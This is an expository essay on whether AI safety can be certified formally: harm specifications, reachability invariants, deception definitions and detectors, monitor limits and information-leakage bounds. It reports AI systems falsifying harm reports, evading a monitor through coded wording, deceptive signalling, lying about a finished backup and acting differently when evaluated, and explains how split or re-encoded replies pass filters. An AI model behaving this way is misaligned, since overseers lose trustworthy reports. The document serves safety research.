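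Still, the theorem is a good reason not to base a certificate on the wording of an output alone. Filters that ignore context have trouble in practice too. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2026 study by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which classifiers meant to detect prompt injection performed near chance on attacks that manipulated the context.

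A test of form can carry a guarantee. *Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024), a later version of the work, proposes "syntactic censorship," which judges texts by their form, as an initial step toward filters with guarantees. The strictest kind allows only outputs from a list approved in advance. Suppose a pharmacy's system can send only 1,000 approved replies. It will never write new instructions for anything, and each choice of reply conveys at most about 10 bits. It also can't answer a question that nobody anticipated.

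### Does a specification always miss something?

The third argument concerns the definition of harm itself. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that no specification can completely capture harm when harm is defined outside the specification. He states the claim in terms of entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty in bits. (It is related to the entropy of physics, but here it applies to facts, not heat.) Write O for the true label of a situation, harmful or not, and S for the specification. H(O) is the uncertainty about the label, and I(O; S) is the mutual information between label and specification. Young's theorem is

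I(O; S) < H(O).

The specification always leaves some uncertainty about what is harmful. Young compares the resulting gap to the halting problem and argues that better rules or more data cannot close it.

His proof sketch has two steps. The label is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would determine the label completely, which contradicts the first step. But the first step is already the conclusion. Mutual information satisfies

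I(O; S) = H(O) − H(O | S),

where H(O | S) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the specification is known. To assume that the label contains information missing from the specification is to assume that H(O | S) is greater than zero, and that is the theorem.

A one-bit example shows that the assumption can be false. A pump runs all day, and its valve is shut half the time, at random. The only harm in question is a burst pipe, which happens whenever the pump runs against a shut valve, so the label's entropy H(O) is 1 bit. The specification is "harmful when the valve is shut," and a sensor supplies the valve's position. The specification always gives the right label, so I(O; S) = H(O) = 1 bit, even though the pipe is entirely external to the written rule. Young proposes the ratio I(O; S)/H(O) as a measure of safety and calls a value below 1 inevitable for all real systems, but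 here the ratio is 1.

Young writes the inequality with ≤ instead of < when he explains how to test the theorem. That version is true of any two variables and allows a perfect specification. He also suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about which cases are harmful. But disagreement is a different quantity, since everyone agrees about the pump and its label still has 1 bit of entropy.

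Young's point about disagreement is stronger when the word "harm" is ambiguous. In his medical example, a hospital has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even a perfect forecast would not settle which choice does less harm, because people weigh the outcomes differently. He measures this ambiguity as the entropy of a concept's possible meanings. If half of a population takes "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter financial loss, the ambiguity is 1.5 bits.

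No rule can agree with all the people who disagree about what counts as harm. This makes a certificate against "harm" in general hard to imagine, but a certificate against burst pipes does not depend on what people think about financial loss. A certificate therefore has to name the harm it excludes, and people who define harm differently will find it incomplete.

### Working backward from a list of harms

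Once somebody has listed the unsafe states of a system, there is a standard way to find out where it is safe. Consider a hospital message service with five states:

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| 1. Waiting | 2 |
| 2. Approved leaflet selected | 3 |
| 3. Leaflet sent | 1 |
| 4. Free-form draft written | 1 or 5 |
| 5. Unreviewed advice sent | 1 |

The hospital lists state 5 as unsafe. Working backward, we find that state 4 can lead to state 5, so state 4 is dangerous too. No other state leads to 4 or 5, so the search ends there. The service can never reach state 5 from states 1, 2 or 3.

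These three states form an invariant. If a step led from one of them to a state from which harm was reachable, harm would be reachable from the first state too, and the search would have removed it. So if the service starts in state 1, it will never send unreviewed advice. The proof holds for any number of messages, however the software chooses among the permitted steps.

Now suppose an update adds a button that lets the service move from state 1 to state 4. State 1 becomes dangerous because it leads to 4, then state 3 because it leads to 1, and then state 2 because it leads to 3. No safe states remain. The hospital can restore the guarantee by blocking the step from 4 to 5, which makes states 1 to 4 safe. The service can then write free-form drafts but can never send them, even helpful ones.

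So a certificate for a harm that depends on meaning is possible when a designer can describe the unsafe states. The description must be complete, but some harms, perhaps including deception, may depend on how several possible runs of a system compare, not on any single state. The search must also be feasible. A system with 300 on-off switches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that there is no general shortcut. For any checker that never errs and that people trust, there is some system with T states that the checker needs nearly T steps to settle, even though a short proof of the answer exists.

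This invariant is also harder to work with than energy, because it is not additive. In a laboratory airlock, either door can safely be open while the other is shut, but it is unsafe for both to be open. An inspector who certifies each door separately and adds the results will miss this, so the safe states have to be worked out for both doors together.

### A small world with a fixed list of harms

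In the November preprint *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) builds such an invariant into a neural network. The proposal is AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that machines should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In Balogh's simulated world, people get thirsty and ask for water, which may be poisoned. The network has two steps to serve each request, but it can also ignore the request and earn a reward for a task of its own.

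Balogh defines harm before any learning takes place. A transition counts as relief, a lapse (the deadline passed), a poisoning, or no harm, and the network cannot change these definitions. An algorithm starts with a list of all states and repeatedly removes those that have no safe action, meaning one that avoids harm now and leads only to states still on the list. It stops when there are no more states to remove. One safe action is enough to keep a state on the list, unlike in the hospital example, because a veto will block the others.

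A veto needs to account for future harm as well as immediate harm. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the network uses the first on its own task, nobody has yet come to harm, but it will then have to either give poison or miss the deadline. Only replacing the water first keeps a harmless option open. Balogh compared several controls from 162 starting points. Avoidable harm occurred in 144 runs with no veto, 18 with a veto that considered only immediate harm, and none with the full calculation. The learned version matched the full calculation from every starting point.

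The veto is also more robust to incentives than a penalty. The network gets 3 points when it is thanked for serving water. If harm carries a fixed penalty of 1,000 points, harm scores higher than serving water once the network's own task is worth more than 1,003. A veto removes the harmful action from the choices, so the size of the reward makes no difference.

The guarantee depends on a correct model of the world and a complete description of the situations in it. When Balogh allowed two people to ask for water at once, the old certificate failed, because a delay that is harmless with one request leaves no time to serve the second person when there are two. In a version with four people, the old certificate permitted 96 unsafe combinations of situation and action. The certificate also preserves whatever judgments it starts with, including, as Balogh notes, a table of wrong ones.

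It also matters whether harm is defined by reports or by the recipients' actual condition. In another trial, Balogh gave the network a way to falsify the report of what had happened. A network that had learned about harm from reports falsified them constantly, and caused harm at 22 times the unavoidable rate while the reported rate stayed at zero. A network that learned from the recipients' actual condition kept harm at the unavoidable level.

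Balogh also tested the method on speech. One word counted as harmful if the network said it to someone, but not if the network only drafted it privately. The trained networks completed all 270 speaking tasks without saying the word. Balogh supplied the rule that made it harmful, so the experiment does not test whether a network can recognize harmful meaning. With ordinary language, a model would first have to work out from a request who needs help and what its answer would do to them, and Balogh leaves that problem open. To cover advice about tablets, for example, the list of unsafe states would have to include the medicine, and often the patient.

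## Deception: a relation between speaker, listener and fact

A hospital can list "unreviewed advice sent" as an unsafe state because its software records what it sent. Such records don't show whether a message deceived anyone, because that depends on what the sender and the recipient believed and on the relevant fact, which may be about neither of them.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share, a definition Ward had developed with other colleagues. The definition refers to the output that causes the belief, the speaker's own belief and intention, the listener's belief, and the fact that makes the listener's belief false.

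Nobody can observe a machine's beliefs directly, so the definition relies on behavior. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the statement is false. An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for acting, meaning that it would be willing to do something else if the outcome were certain anyway.

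Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a small war game. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and otherwise weak. It knows its own strength, but its opponent does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent gets 1 point for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone.

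The signaller does best by always defending, and the opponent by attacking only when it sees a retreat. A weak signaller scores 2 if it defends, but if it retreats it is attacked and scores 1. Defending when weak meets every condition for deception. The opponent has a false belief, because it acts as if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have attacked had it seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller knows that it is weak. It also defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and score 3 if the opponent were certain to hold back. The same move is honest when the signaller is strong.

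### One sentence in four situations

Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's files sends an operator the message "The backup finished." The agent wants her to close the job. If she believes the message, she will erase the original files.

| Situation | Agent believes the backup finished | Operator knows it is role-play | Backup did finish | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | No | No | No | Yes |
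| Mistake | Yes | No | No | No |
| Drill | No | Yes | No | No |
| Failed lie | No | No | Yes | No |

Each of the other situations differs from the lie in one respect. In the mistake, the agent has misread a log and believes what it tells the operator. She still loses her files, so a certificate against deception would not have protected them. In the drill, the operator is taking part in a training exercise and does not believe the message. In the failed lie, the agent tries to mislead her, but the backup has finished without its knowledge, so she ends up with a true belief. A developer worried about the agent's future behavior may want to count the failed lie as deception too. The definition would then no longer depend on whether the backup had finished, but it would still depend on the beliefs and the intention.

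A filter that reads only the message has to treat all four situations alike. If it blocks the message, it stops one deception and three messages that deceive nobody.

Inspecting the agent's whole computer would help identify deception, but it would not be enough. Suppose the backup disk is in another building, the log on the agent's computer reads "failed," and the agent tells its operator that the backup finished. At one company the log is right, while at another the backup did finish and a faulty logging program recorded a failure. The two agents' computers can match bit for bit, so any number calculated from their contents is the same for both, even though the first agent has deceived its operator and the second has only tried to.

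The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related point about meaning in 1975. He imagined a planet identical to Earth except that its rivers contain a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew the chemistry, a person on Earth and his double on the other planet could have had the same thoughts about "water," yet the word referred to different liquids. Putnam concluded that the meaning of people's words depends partly on their surroundings. Similarly, "the backup" refers to a different disk in each company, and nothing inside the two computers determines which disk it is or whether the copy on it is complete.

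### Putting the surroundings into the state

One reply is that this defines the system too narrowly. The mother in Feynman's story had to watch the window as well as the toy box, and an inspector could include the disk and the operator in the system's state. The lie and the failed lie would then be different states, and a certificate could exclude one of them.

Checking for deception can work in small worlds. Sahbane and colleagues built a shield that runs during training and replaces a deceptive policy with a safe one. It starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better-scoring one only after testing it for deception in every possible setting. In a war game with two settings, strong and weak, the shielded agent learned the best honest policy, while an agent trained without a shield learned to deceive.

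Like the shield, a training method that ignores the signaller's influence on the opponent produced an honest agent in the war game. In a second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and usually can score only by helping the other player guess it, but one time in ten it would gain more from a wrong guess. An agent trained to ignore its influence learned nothing in this game, not even to help honestly, because it could score only by influencing the other player. The shield checked all six settings and again found the best honest policy.

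Both games last one move, and the other player's policy never changes. Sahbane and colleagues call the examples simplistic and warn that checking every setting might become intractable in larger games. For the backup agent, the designer would also need reliable data on what the operator believes. No sensor can measure whether she took the message seriously, although one can measure the condition of a disk.

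### True statements that mislead together

Even with a complete description of the state, deception would not add up as energy does. Suppose a backup started at noon and a power cut stopped it at 12:05. The agent truthfully tells the operator, "The backup started at noon," and, "The log shows no errors." If she heard only the first statement, she would wait for more news, and if she heard only the second, she would wonder whether anything had run. Hearing both, she concludes that the backup ran without trouble. If the agent chose the statements to lead her to that conclusion, it deceived her, even though either statement alone would have been harmless.

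False statements can also cancel out. Suppose another backup starts at 2:00 and takes two hours, but the agent tells the operator that it started at 1:00 and takes three. The false start time alone would make her expect it to finish at 3:00, and the false duration alone would make her expect 5:00. Together, they make her expect 4:00, which is correct, so she unplugs the disk at a safe moment. She still has false beliefs about the start time and the duration, but not about the finish time, which is what she needs to know to avoid losing the files.

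Deception is not conserved either. If the operator wrongly believes at 3:00 that the backup has finished, and it finishes at 4:00, her belief becomes true without anyone sending a message.

An inspector therefore cannot limit total deception by limiting the deception in each message and adding up the limits. The same is true for a group of agents, because one could report the start time and another the clean log, and each would pass an inspection of its own messages.

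### Comparing runs

Computer security researchers met a similar problem when they tried to protect secrets. They call the sequence of states in one run of a system a trace. A trace property is a rule that each run passes or fails on its own, and a system satisfies it if every run passes. "Never send anything over the network after reading a file" is a trace property. The invariants for the chessboard and the hospital also prove trace properties, because they show that no run reaches a bad state.

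*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a rule about the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is that the mean response time over all runs must be at most one second. A run with a five-second delay may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so nobody can judge it in isolation. Another example is noninterference, a confidentiality policy which requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance see. To check it, an inspector has to compare a run with what the low-clearance users would have seen without those commands.

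Removing some of a system's possible runs can never break a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. It can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. Removing runs until the program always outputs the secret bit breaks this policy, even though the original program could have produced every remaining run. Vetoes like the one in Balogh's simulated world also remove runs, so they can break hyperproperties too.

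*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a run and stops it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. A safety property can be checked on each run alone and requires that some bad event, recognizable after finitely many steps, never happens. Whether a run leaks information depends on what could have happened in other runs, so no such monitor can enforce exactly the policy that nothing leaks. It can enforce a stricter policy that prevents all leaks, but that policy may also block harmless runs, or in the extreme case every run. The result does not cover tools that analyze a program's code, since those can account for runs that never occur.

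Whether a rule against deception is a trace property, one that can be checked on each run separately, depends on how deception is defined. "Never report that the backup finished unless it did" is a trace property, and a monitor with access to the disk can enforce it. The rule blocks a false report whether the agent is lying, mistaken or taking part in a drill. It does not block other kinds of misleading messages, which an agent can send through any channel it has permission to use. A rule against contradicting the agent's own beliefs would also be a trace property if the state contained a reliable record of those beliefs, but nobody has such a record for a language model. The behavioral definition depends instead on what the agent would have done if it had observed something else, or if the outcome had been certain, so a monitor cannot tell from a single run whether an agent is deceiving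 anyone in this sense.

An agent might report "The backup finished" every night without checking. On nights when the backup does finish, a monitor that compares the report with the disk finds nothing wrong. To distinguish this agent from a careful one, an inspector has to find out what it would have reported if the backup had failed.

An invariant can sometimes still rule out deception. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a fixed number of runs, k, is always enough to expose a violation of a hyperproperty, the hyperproperty is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For the backup agent, an inspector could take two copies with identical disks and logs, tell only one of them that the operator will erase the originals, and require both to always send the same report. A proof that no permitted step makes the reports differ would show that the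 agent's report does not depend on what the operator will do with it.

Pairing the copies squares the number of states, which makes the search much larger. The rule can show that a speaker ignores the consequences of its words, but it can't show that the words are true. For example, it permits an agent that reports "finished" every night, because both copies would send the same false report.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

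Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to get both independence from consequences and accuracy through training. The core of their planned system, Scientist AI, is a Predictor that answers questions with probabilities. It starts from a fixed dataset and a prior, which assigns initial probabilities to possible worlds. It learns to approximate the posterior, the probabilities that follow from updating the prior on the data. The dataset separates facts from claims. A web page that calls the Earth flat enters it as "this page said that the Earth is flat," so the Predictor has to explain the claim but need not repeat it.

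In this proposal, an honest Predictor is one that is calibrated and not strategic, though it can still be wrong. The proposal targets the speaker's intention, one of the four parts of the definition of deception. If the likely effects of an answer do not influence the answer, the Predictor is not trying to cause any belief, even when a listener ends up with a false one.

They express this as a symmetry, consequence invariance. Take any reshuffling σ of possible worlds that leaves the past as it is and preserves the prior probability of every event. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ, every question y and every context x,

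Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx),

where σy is the event that y turns into under the reshuffling. For example, σ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. An invariant predictor, given no other information about the toss, has to assign heads and tails the same probability.

The exact posterior P has this symmetry. Write D for the data and P₀ for the prior. The data belong to the past, so σ leaves D unchanged, and σ also preserves prior probabilities. Therefore

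P(σy | σx) = P₀(σy, σx, D) ÷ P₀(σx, D) = P₀(y, x, D) ÷ P₀(x, D) = P(y | x).

This symmetry limits the predictor's answers directly, without a conserved quantity. It connects only futures that can't be distinguished using the prior and the past, so the predictor can still give different answers to most questions. The symmetry behind the argument about re-encoded messages is not restricted in this way.

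Bengio and colleagues use a marker on a number line to illustrate what the symmetry rules out. At each turn the marker moves one step right or left. The chance of a step right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that is between 1/4 and 3/4, so any forecast in that range makes itself accurate. A predictor could therefore steer the marker toward 5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and tests of accuracy would not reveal this.

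Consequence invariance would rule out the steering predictor, which announces 3/4 at both −3 and 3. Swapping left and right is one of the permitted reshufflings, so a predictor that announces 3/4 at −3 has to announce 1/4 at 3. But a predictor that steers toward 0 meets this condition, because it announces 3/4 at −3 and 1/4 at 3. Consequence invariance guarantees only that the predictor has no preference among outcomes that are indistinguishable on the evidence. It allows a preference for 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is.

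A half-trained predictor will break the symmetry by making lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require symmetry of the training process, not of every predictor it produces. Training may penalize a predictor for departing from the posterior, but it may not reward one for the future effects of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning (training by reward) on those effects. Developers also may not choose among saved versions of the Predictor by what happened after release.

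### The safety theorem

The safety theorem concerns a Predictor behind a guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, H. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of H compared with withholding the answer. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the guardrail withholds it. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail still raises the odds of H by more than an allowed amount. The theorem says that at every step of training

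probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Randomly initialized predictors can be sorted into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can make the dangerous share of a band at most C times larger. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the share across all bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

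The bound is useful only if C and R are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They argue that C is small because training receives no signal about consequences, so it could favor dangerous predictors only by accident. For R, they consider harms that a predictor could cause only by making many matching mistakes about safety. This argument resembles a necessity premise in which the resource is coordinated error.

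Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

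Independence seems doubtful here. A predictor that had learned one false generalization, such as that flattery never harms anyone, might make all 10,000 errors at once. If one predictor in a hundred had learned it, the share would be nearer 1% than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even if such a broad error raised the training loss and moved the predictor to a different band, it would still count, because R is the largest share in any band, including those with high loss. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors would not be rare if the dangerous errors lined up with ways in which predictors of similar loss commonly vary.

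Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, as they also concede. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a low estimate of R, but searching and finding none would not confirm it. Nobody has yet finished a method for sorting data into facts and claims; so far there is only a list of requirements for one.

The designers also have to define H. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but they think an imperfect one is enough here because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. The odds of H are computed from the posterior, so the calculation could miss a hazard that isn't in the data. Many answers that each raise the odds slightly could also raise them a lot in total. The safety argument assumes this would not happen with the exact posterior. The guarantee does not cover honest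 mistakes, misuse, or agents built around the Predictor.

### Detecting deception in existing models

Current language models lack such a guarantee, so researchers are trying to detect deception instead. A detector might read a model's internal activity or ask it follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?" In principle, it could distinguish the lie about the backup from the mistake because the agent's beliefs differ, but it would also have to check the disk to distinguish the lie from the failed lie.

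To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks such examples. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve a goal. Many supposed examples may instead be drills, mistakes or reflexes.

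Role-play is the easiest way to get a model to say something deceptive. In one example from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues caution that asking the question may have made the models suspicious.

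Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and label a contradictory answer in another as a lie, but a prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different model, and found it very hard to make it admit that it wasn't. They think its belief about its identity had changed, in which case its answer was closer to a mistake than to a lie. By contrast, telling a model in a MASK scenario to stop role-playing almost always made it drop the character.

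Behavior that looks deceptive may also be a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether it changes tactics when the owner is clearly skeptical. The same doubt applies to a model trained to assess loan applications. Its reward favored certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model began describing applicants from disfavored groups more critically, which got past the monitor. That could be a plan to conceal something or a habit acquired in training, and only experiments that vary the circumstances could show which.

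A deliberately wrong answer is not always meant to deceive. Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a multiple-choice question about viruses, posed by a user who claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter reply. The model often gave a wrong letter, then explained that it had done so on purpose.

Known falsehoods are easier to collect as examples than deception, but a tester still has to establish what the model believes. Testers can also take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is clear. But this method labels all unwritten deception as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch that kind of deception. The most sophisticated cases of deception that Smith and colleagues knew of in 2025 still relied on written reasoning, though they expect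 that more capable models might manage without it. Labels for honest behavior are also uncertain, since Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behavior.

Smith and colleagues still think a detector that worked even somewhat better than chance would be useful, for example to flag suspicious behavior during safety tests. A guarantee would take far more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one deception in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 confirmed deceptions, representative of those the detector will face, and the detector would have to catch every one.

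## Weapons assistance measured as information leaked

Weapons assistance, unlike deception, does not depend on what the speaker believes or intends. A model that gives a stranger the missing step of a dangerous procedure has helped him, even if it misread his request or was playing a part in a story. The help is the information the stranger gained, which can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory.

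### Bits about a secret

Suppose a reader knows every step of a procedure except which of four settings to use on a machine. He thinks each is equally likely to be right, so his uncertainty is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A true reply that rules out two of the settings leaves him with 1 bit of uncertainty, so it has given him 1 bit of information. A reply unrelated to the settings gives him 0 bits, however long it is.

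The mutual information I(X; Y) between a secret X and a reply Y is this gain averaged over all possible secrets and replies.

The length of a reply limits how much information it can carry. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) calculated that a teletype with 32 symbols can carry at most 5 bits per symbol, because log₂ 32 = 5. By the same reasoning, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 16.6 bits. An inspector can therefore calculate the limit for a reply from its length and the vocabulary size, without reading it.

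### Processing cannot add information

A security camera photographs a license plate, and in the blurry image one character is equally likely to be a 3 or an 8. Software can sharpen the image, but it cannot determine from the photograph alone which character was on the plate.

The general rule is the data processing inequality. If Z comes from Y alone, by any procedure, random or not, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

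The proof splits the information that Y and Z together give about X in two different ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z).

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X for somebody who already knows Y. It is zero because Z comes from Y alone. The term I(X; Y | Z) is the information Y adds about X for somebody who already knows Z, and it cannot be negative. Therefore, I(X; Y) is at least as large as I(X; Z).

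For weapons assistance, X is a dangerous fact, Y is the model's reply, and Z is whatever the user makes of the reply. However clever the user or his software, Z cannot contain more information about the fact than the reply did. We can be sure of this without knowing the user's methods, just as Feynman did not need to look inside the weight-lifting machine. The inequality also applies at an earlier stage, to facts about which the model's training data contained no information.

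*Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (Levin, 2026; first appeared in 1984) proves a similar rule for individual objects instead of averages. It measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Levin calls such rules "conservation inequalities" and illustrates his own with an example: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

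Mutual information is not strictly conserved, because it can fall, as it does when the user loses the reply and forgets it. But processing can never increase it, which is enough for the resource argument. Entropy follows a similar rule in the opposite direction, since it never falls in an isolated system. The lecture notes *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) trace both rules, at least indirectly, to a more general principle about how measures of distance between probability distributions change over time.

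Reversibly re-encoding a message does not change the mutual information it carries, because neither encoding nor decoding can increase it. Shannon proved the corresponding result for entropy. A device that transforms a stream of symbols never raises its entropy, and it leaves the entropy unchanged if another device can reverse the transformation. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, considers this independence from representation a distinctive feature of information theory. A limit on mutual information therefore still applies to re-encoded messages that get past filters based on wording.

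The limit holds because it does not depend on what a message means. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, explains that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent as information. But he adds that the engineering aspects are not necessarily irrelevant to the meaning. A certificate against weapons assistance would depend on this connection, since a limit on bits would have to restrict what people can do with them.

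### Outside sources and hard sums

The inequality requires that Z come from Y alone. If the software that sharpens the photograph can also look up which plates exist, it may well be able to tell the 3 from the 8. Similarly, a person who asks a model for help also has textbooks, colleagues and search engines, and a reply that means little by itself may be decisive when combined with something they already have.

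A less obvious gap is that, in information theory, everything that follows logically from what a reader has counts as already known to him. The number 8,633 has only one pair of prime factors, 89 and 97, so a reply that names them carries 0 bits for a reader who has the number. The same is true for a number hundreds of digits long, even though his computer might not finish factoring it in his lifetime. A model that calculates, designs or finds errors for its user could therefore help him a great deal while giving him no information by this measure.

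An evaluator could capture such help by measuring what the user actually believes before and after the reply. But then the inequality no longer holds, because a person can become more confident of an answer by working it out without any reply.

### Leakage toward a forbidden answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) turn these ideas into a safety measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They argue that the usual tests are wrong to check whether any single reply is impermissible, because a user may be able to infer a dangerous answer from replies that are all permissible. They propose measuring how much more the user believes the dangerous answer after reading the replies.

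Write p for the reader's probability for the forbidden answer before the exchange, and q for his probability after it. The impermissible information leakage is

q × log₂(q ÷ p).

A reader guessing among four options starts with a 0.25 probability of being right. If the exchange raises this to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log₂ 3.6, or about 1.66 bits. If he becomes certain of the right option, the leakage is the full 2 bits.

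The factor q is included because the ratio alone doesn't show how likely the reader is to pick the forbidden answer. If one reader's probability of picking it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and another's rises from 0.001 to 0.009, both have become nine times as confident, which is about 3.17 bits, but the second is still almost sure not to pick it. With the factor, the leakage is about 2.85 bits for the first reader and 0.03 bits for the second.

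Ordinary mutual information would also count changes in belief that a provider has no reason to prevent. For example, a reply that convinces the reader of a harmless wrong setting removes all 2 bits of his uncertainty, but the leakage is zero under Glukhov and colleagues' measure because he is no closer to the forbidden answer. They prove that the average of their measure still obeys the data processing inequality.

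In their experiments, a model behind safety filters leaked measurable information about test questions on hazardous knowledge, though the filters flagged few of the exchanges.

### What a small budget costs

To turn the measure into a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues require a limit, ε, on the expected leakage. The limit has to hold for the worst choice of questions and for every reader in a specified collection. They then describe a simple mechanism that satisfies it. The provider sends the model's reply with probability t and otherwise sends a blank, where

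t = ε ÷ L

and L is the most that any single reply can be expected to leak. (If L is smaller than ε, every reply goes out.) Chance has to decide which replies go out. A filter that went blank only when the model was about to name the right setting would confirm the setting by going blank.

Suppose a reply can leak 1 bit, and the provider tolerates 1 bit in total over 100 replies. If leaks add up, each reply may leak 0.01 bits on average, so t is 0.01 ÷ 1, or 1%. An honest user with 100 questions would get about one answer and 99 blanks. Glukhov and colleagues prove that when blanks are worthless, the mechanism reduces the model's usefulness to exactly t times its original level.

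Even at that price, the protection is weaker than it looks, because the limit applies to an average. A user who asks the same 1-bit question 100 times gets at least one answer with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The expected leakage is then about 0.63 bits, which is within the budget, but he has a 63% chance of learning the whole secret. To keep that chance below 1%, the provider could send only about one reply in 10,000.

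The provider could apply the mechanism only to dangerous subjects. It would then need a way to recognize them, and the guarantee would be no more reliable than that recognition.

A cleverer mechanism might do better than random blanks, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that covers every mechanism of this kind. What an honest user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three amounts:

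- the leakage limit ε
- the uncertainty that would remain about his own question if he knew the answer to the attacker's question
- the information the reply gives about permissible answers to the attacker's question

This has to hold for every forbidden question, so the one closest to the user's own question matters most. For a cook, the second amount is large, because knowing how to make a weapon would tell her nothing about making soup, and the theorem hardly restricts her. For a vaccine researcher whose question has the same answer as the attacker's, the second amount is zero. He can learn at most ε, unless the reply steers people toward permissible answers, which are no use to him. He and the attacker want the same information, so no mechanism can give it to only one of them without knowing who is asking.

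### Two replies that reveal nothing

Leaks need not add up, although the 1% calculation assumed they do. Let S be a secret bit and let K be the result of a coin toss, also written as 0 or 1. Then "S xor K" is 0 when S and K are the same and 1 when they differ.

| Secret S | Coin K | S xor K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

K alone is the result of a coin toss, so it reveals nothing about the secret, S. S xor K alone also reveals nothing about S, because it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whichever value S has. Each reply on its own therefore leaks exactly 0 bits. But a reader who has both can work out S, which equals S xor K if K is 0 and is the opposite if K is 1, so the pair leaks 1 bit.

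Energy never behaves like this. Two empty fuel tanks don't make a full one, so a fuel inspector can add up the readings.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a composition theorem that allows for the problem. If each of k replies leaks at most ε, the total leakage is at most

k × ε + D.

D measures how much the replies depend on one another. For each reply after the first, it counts the information that the earlier replies give about that reply to somebody who already knows the secret. In the example, k × ε is 0. Somebody who knows S and has seen K can predict S xor K with certainty, so K gives them 1 bit of information about that reply. D is therefore 1, and the theorem gives the right total. But the provider cannot get that total by measuring the replies one at a time.

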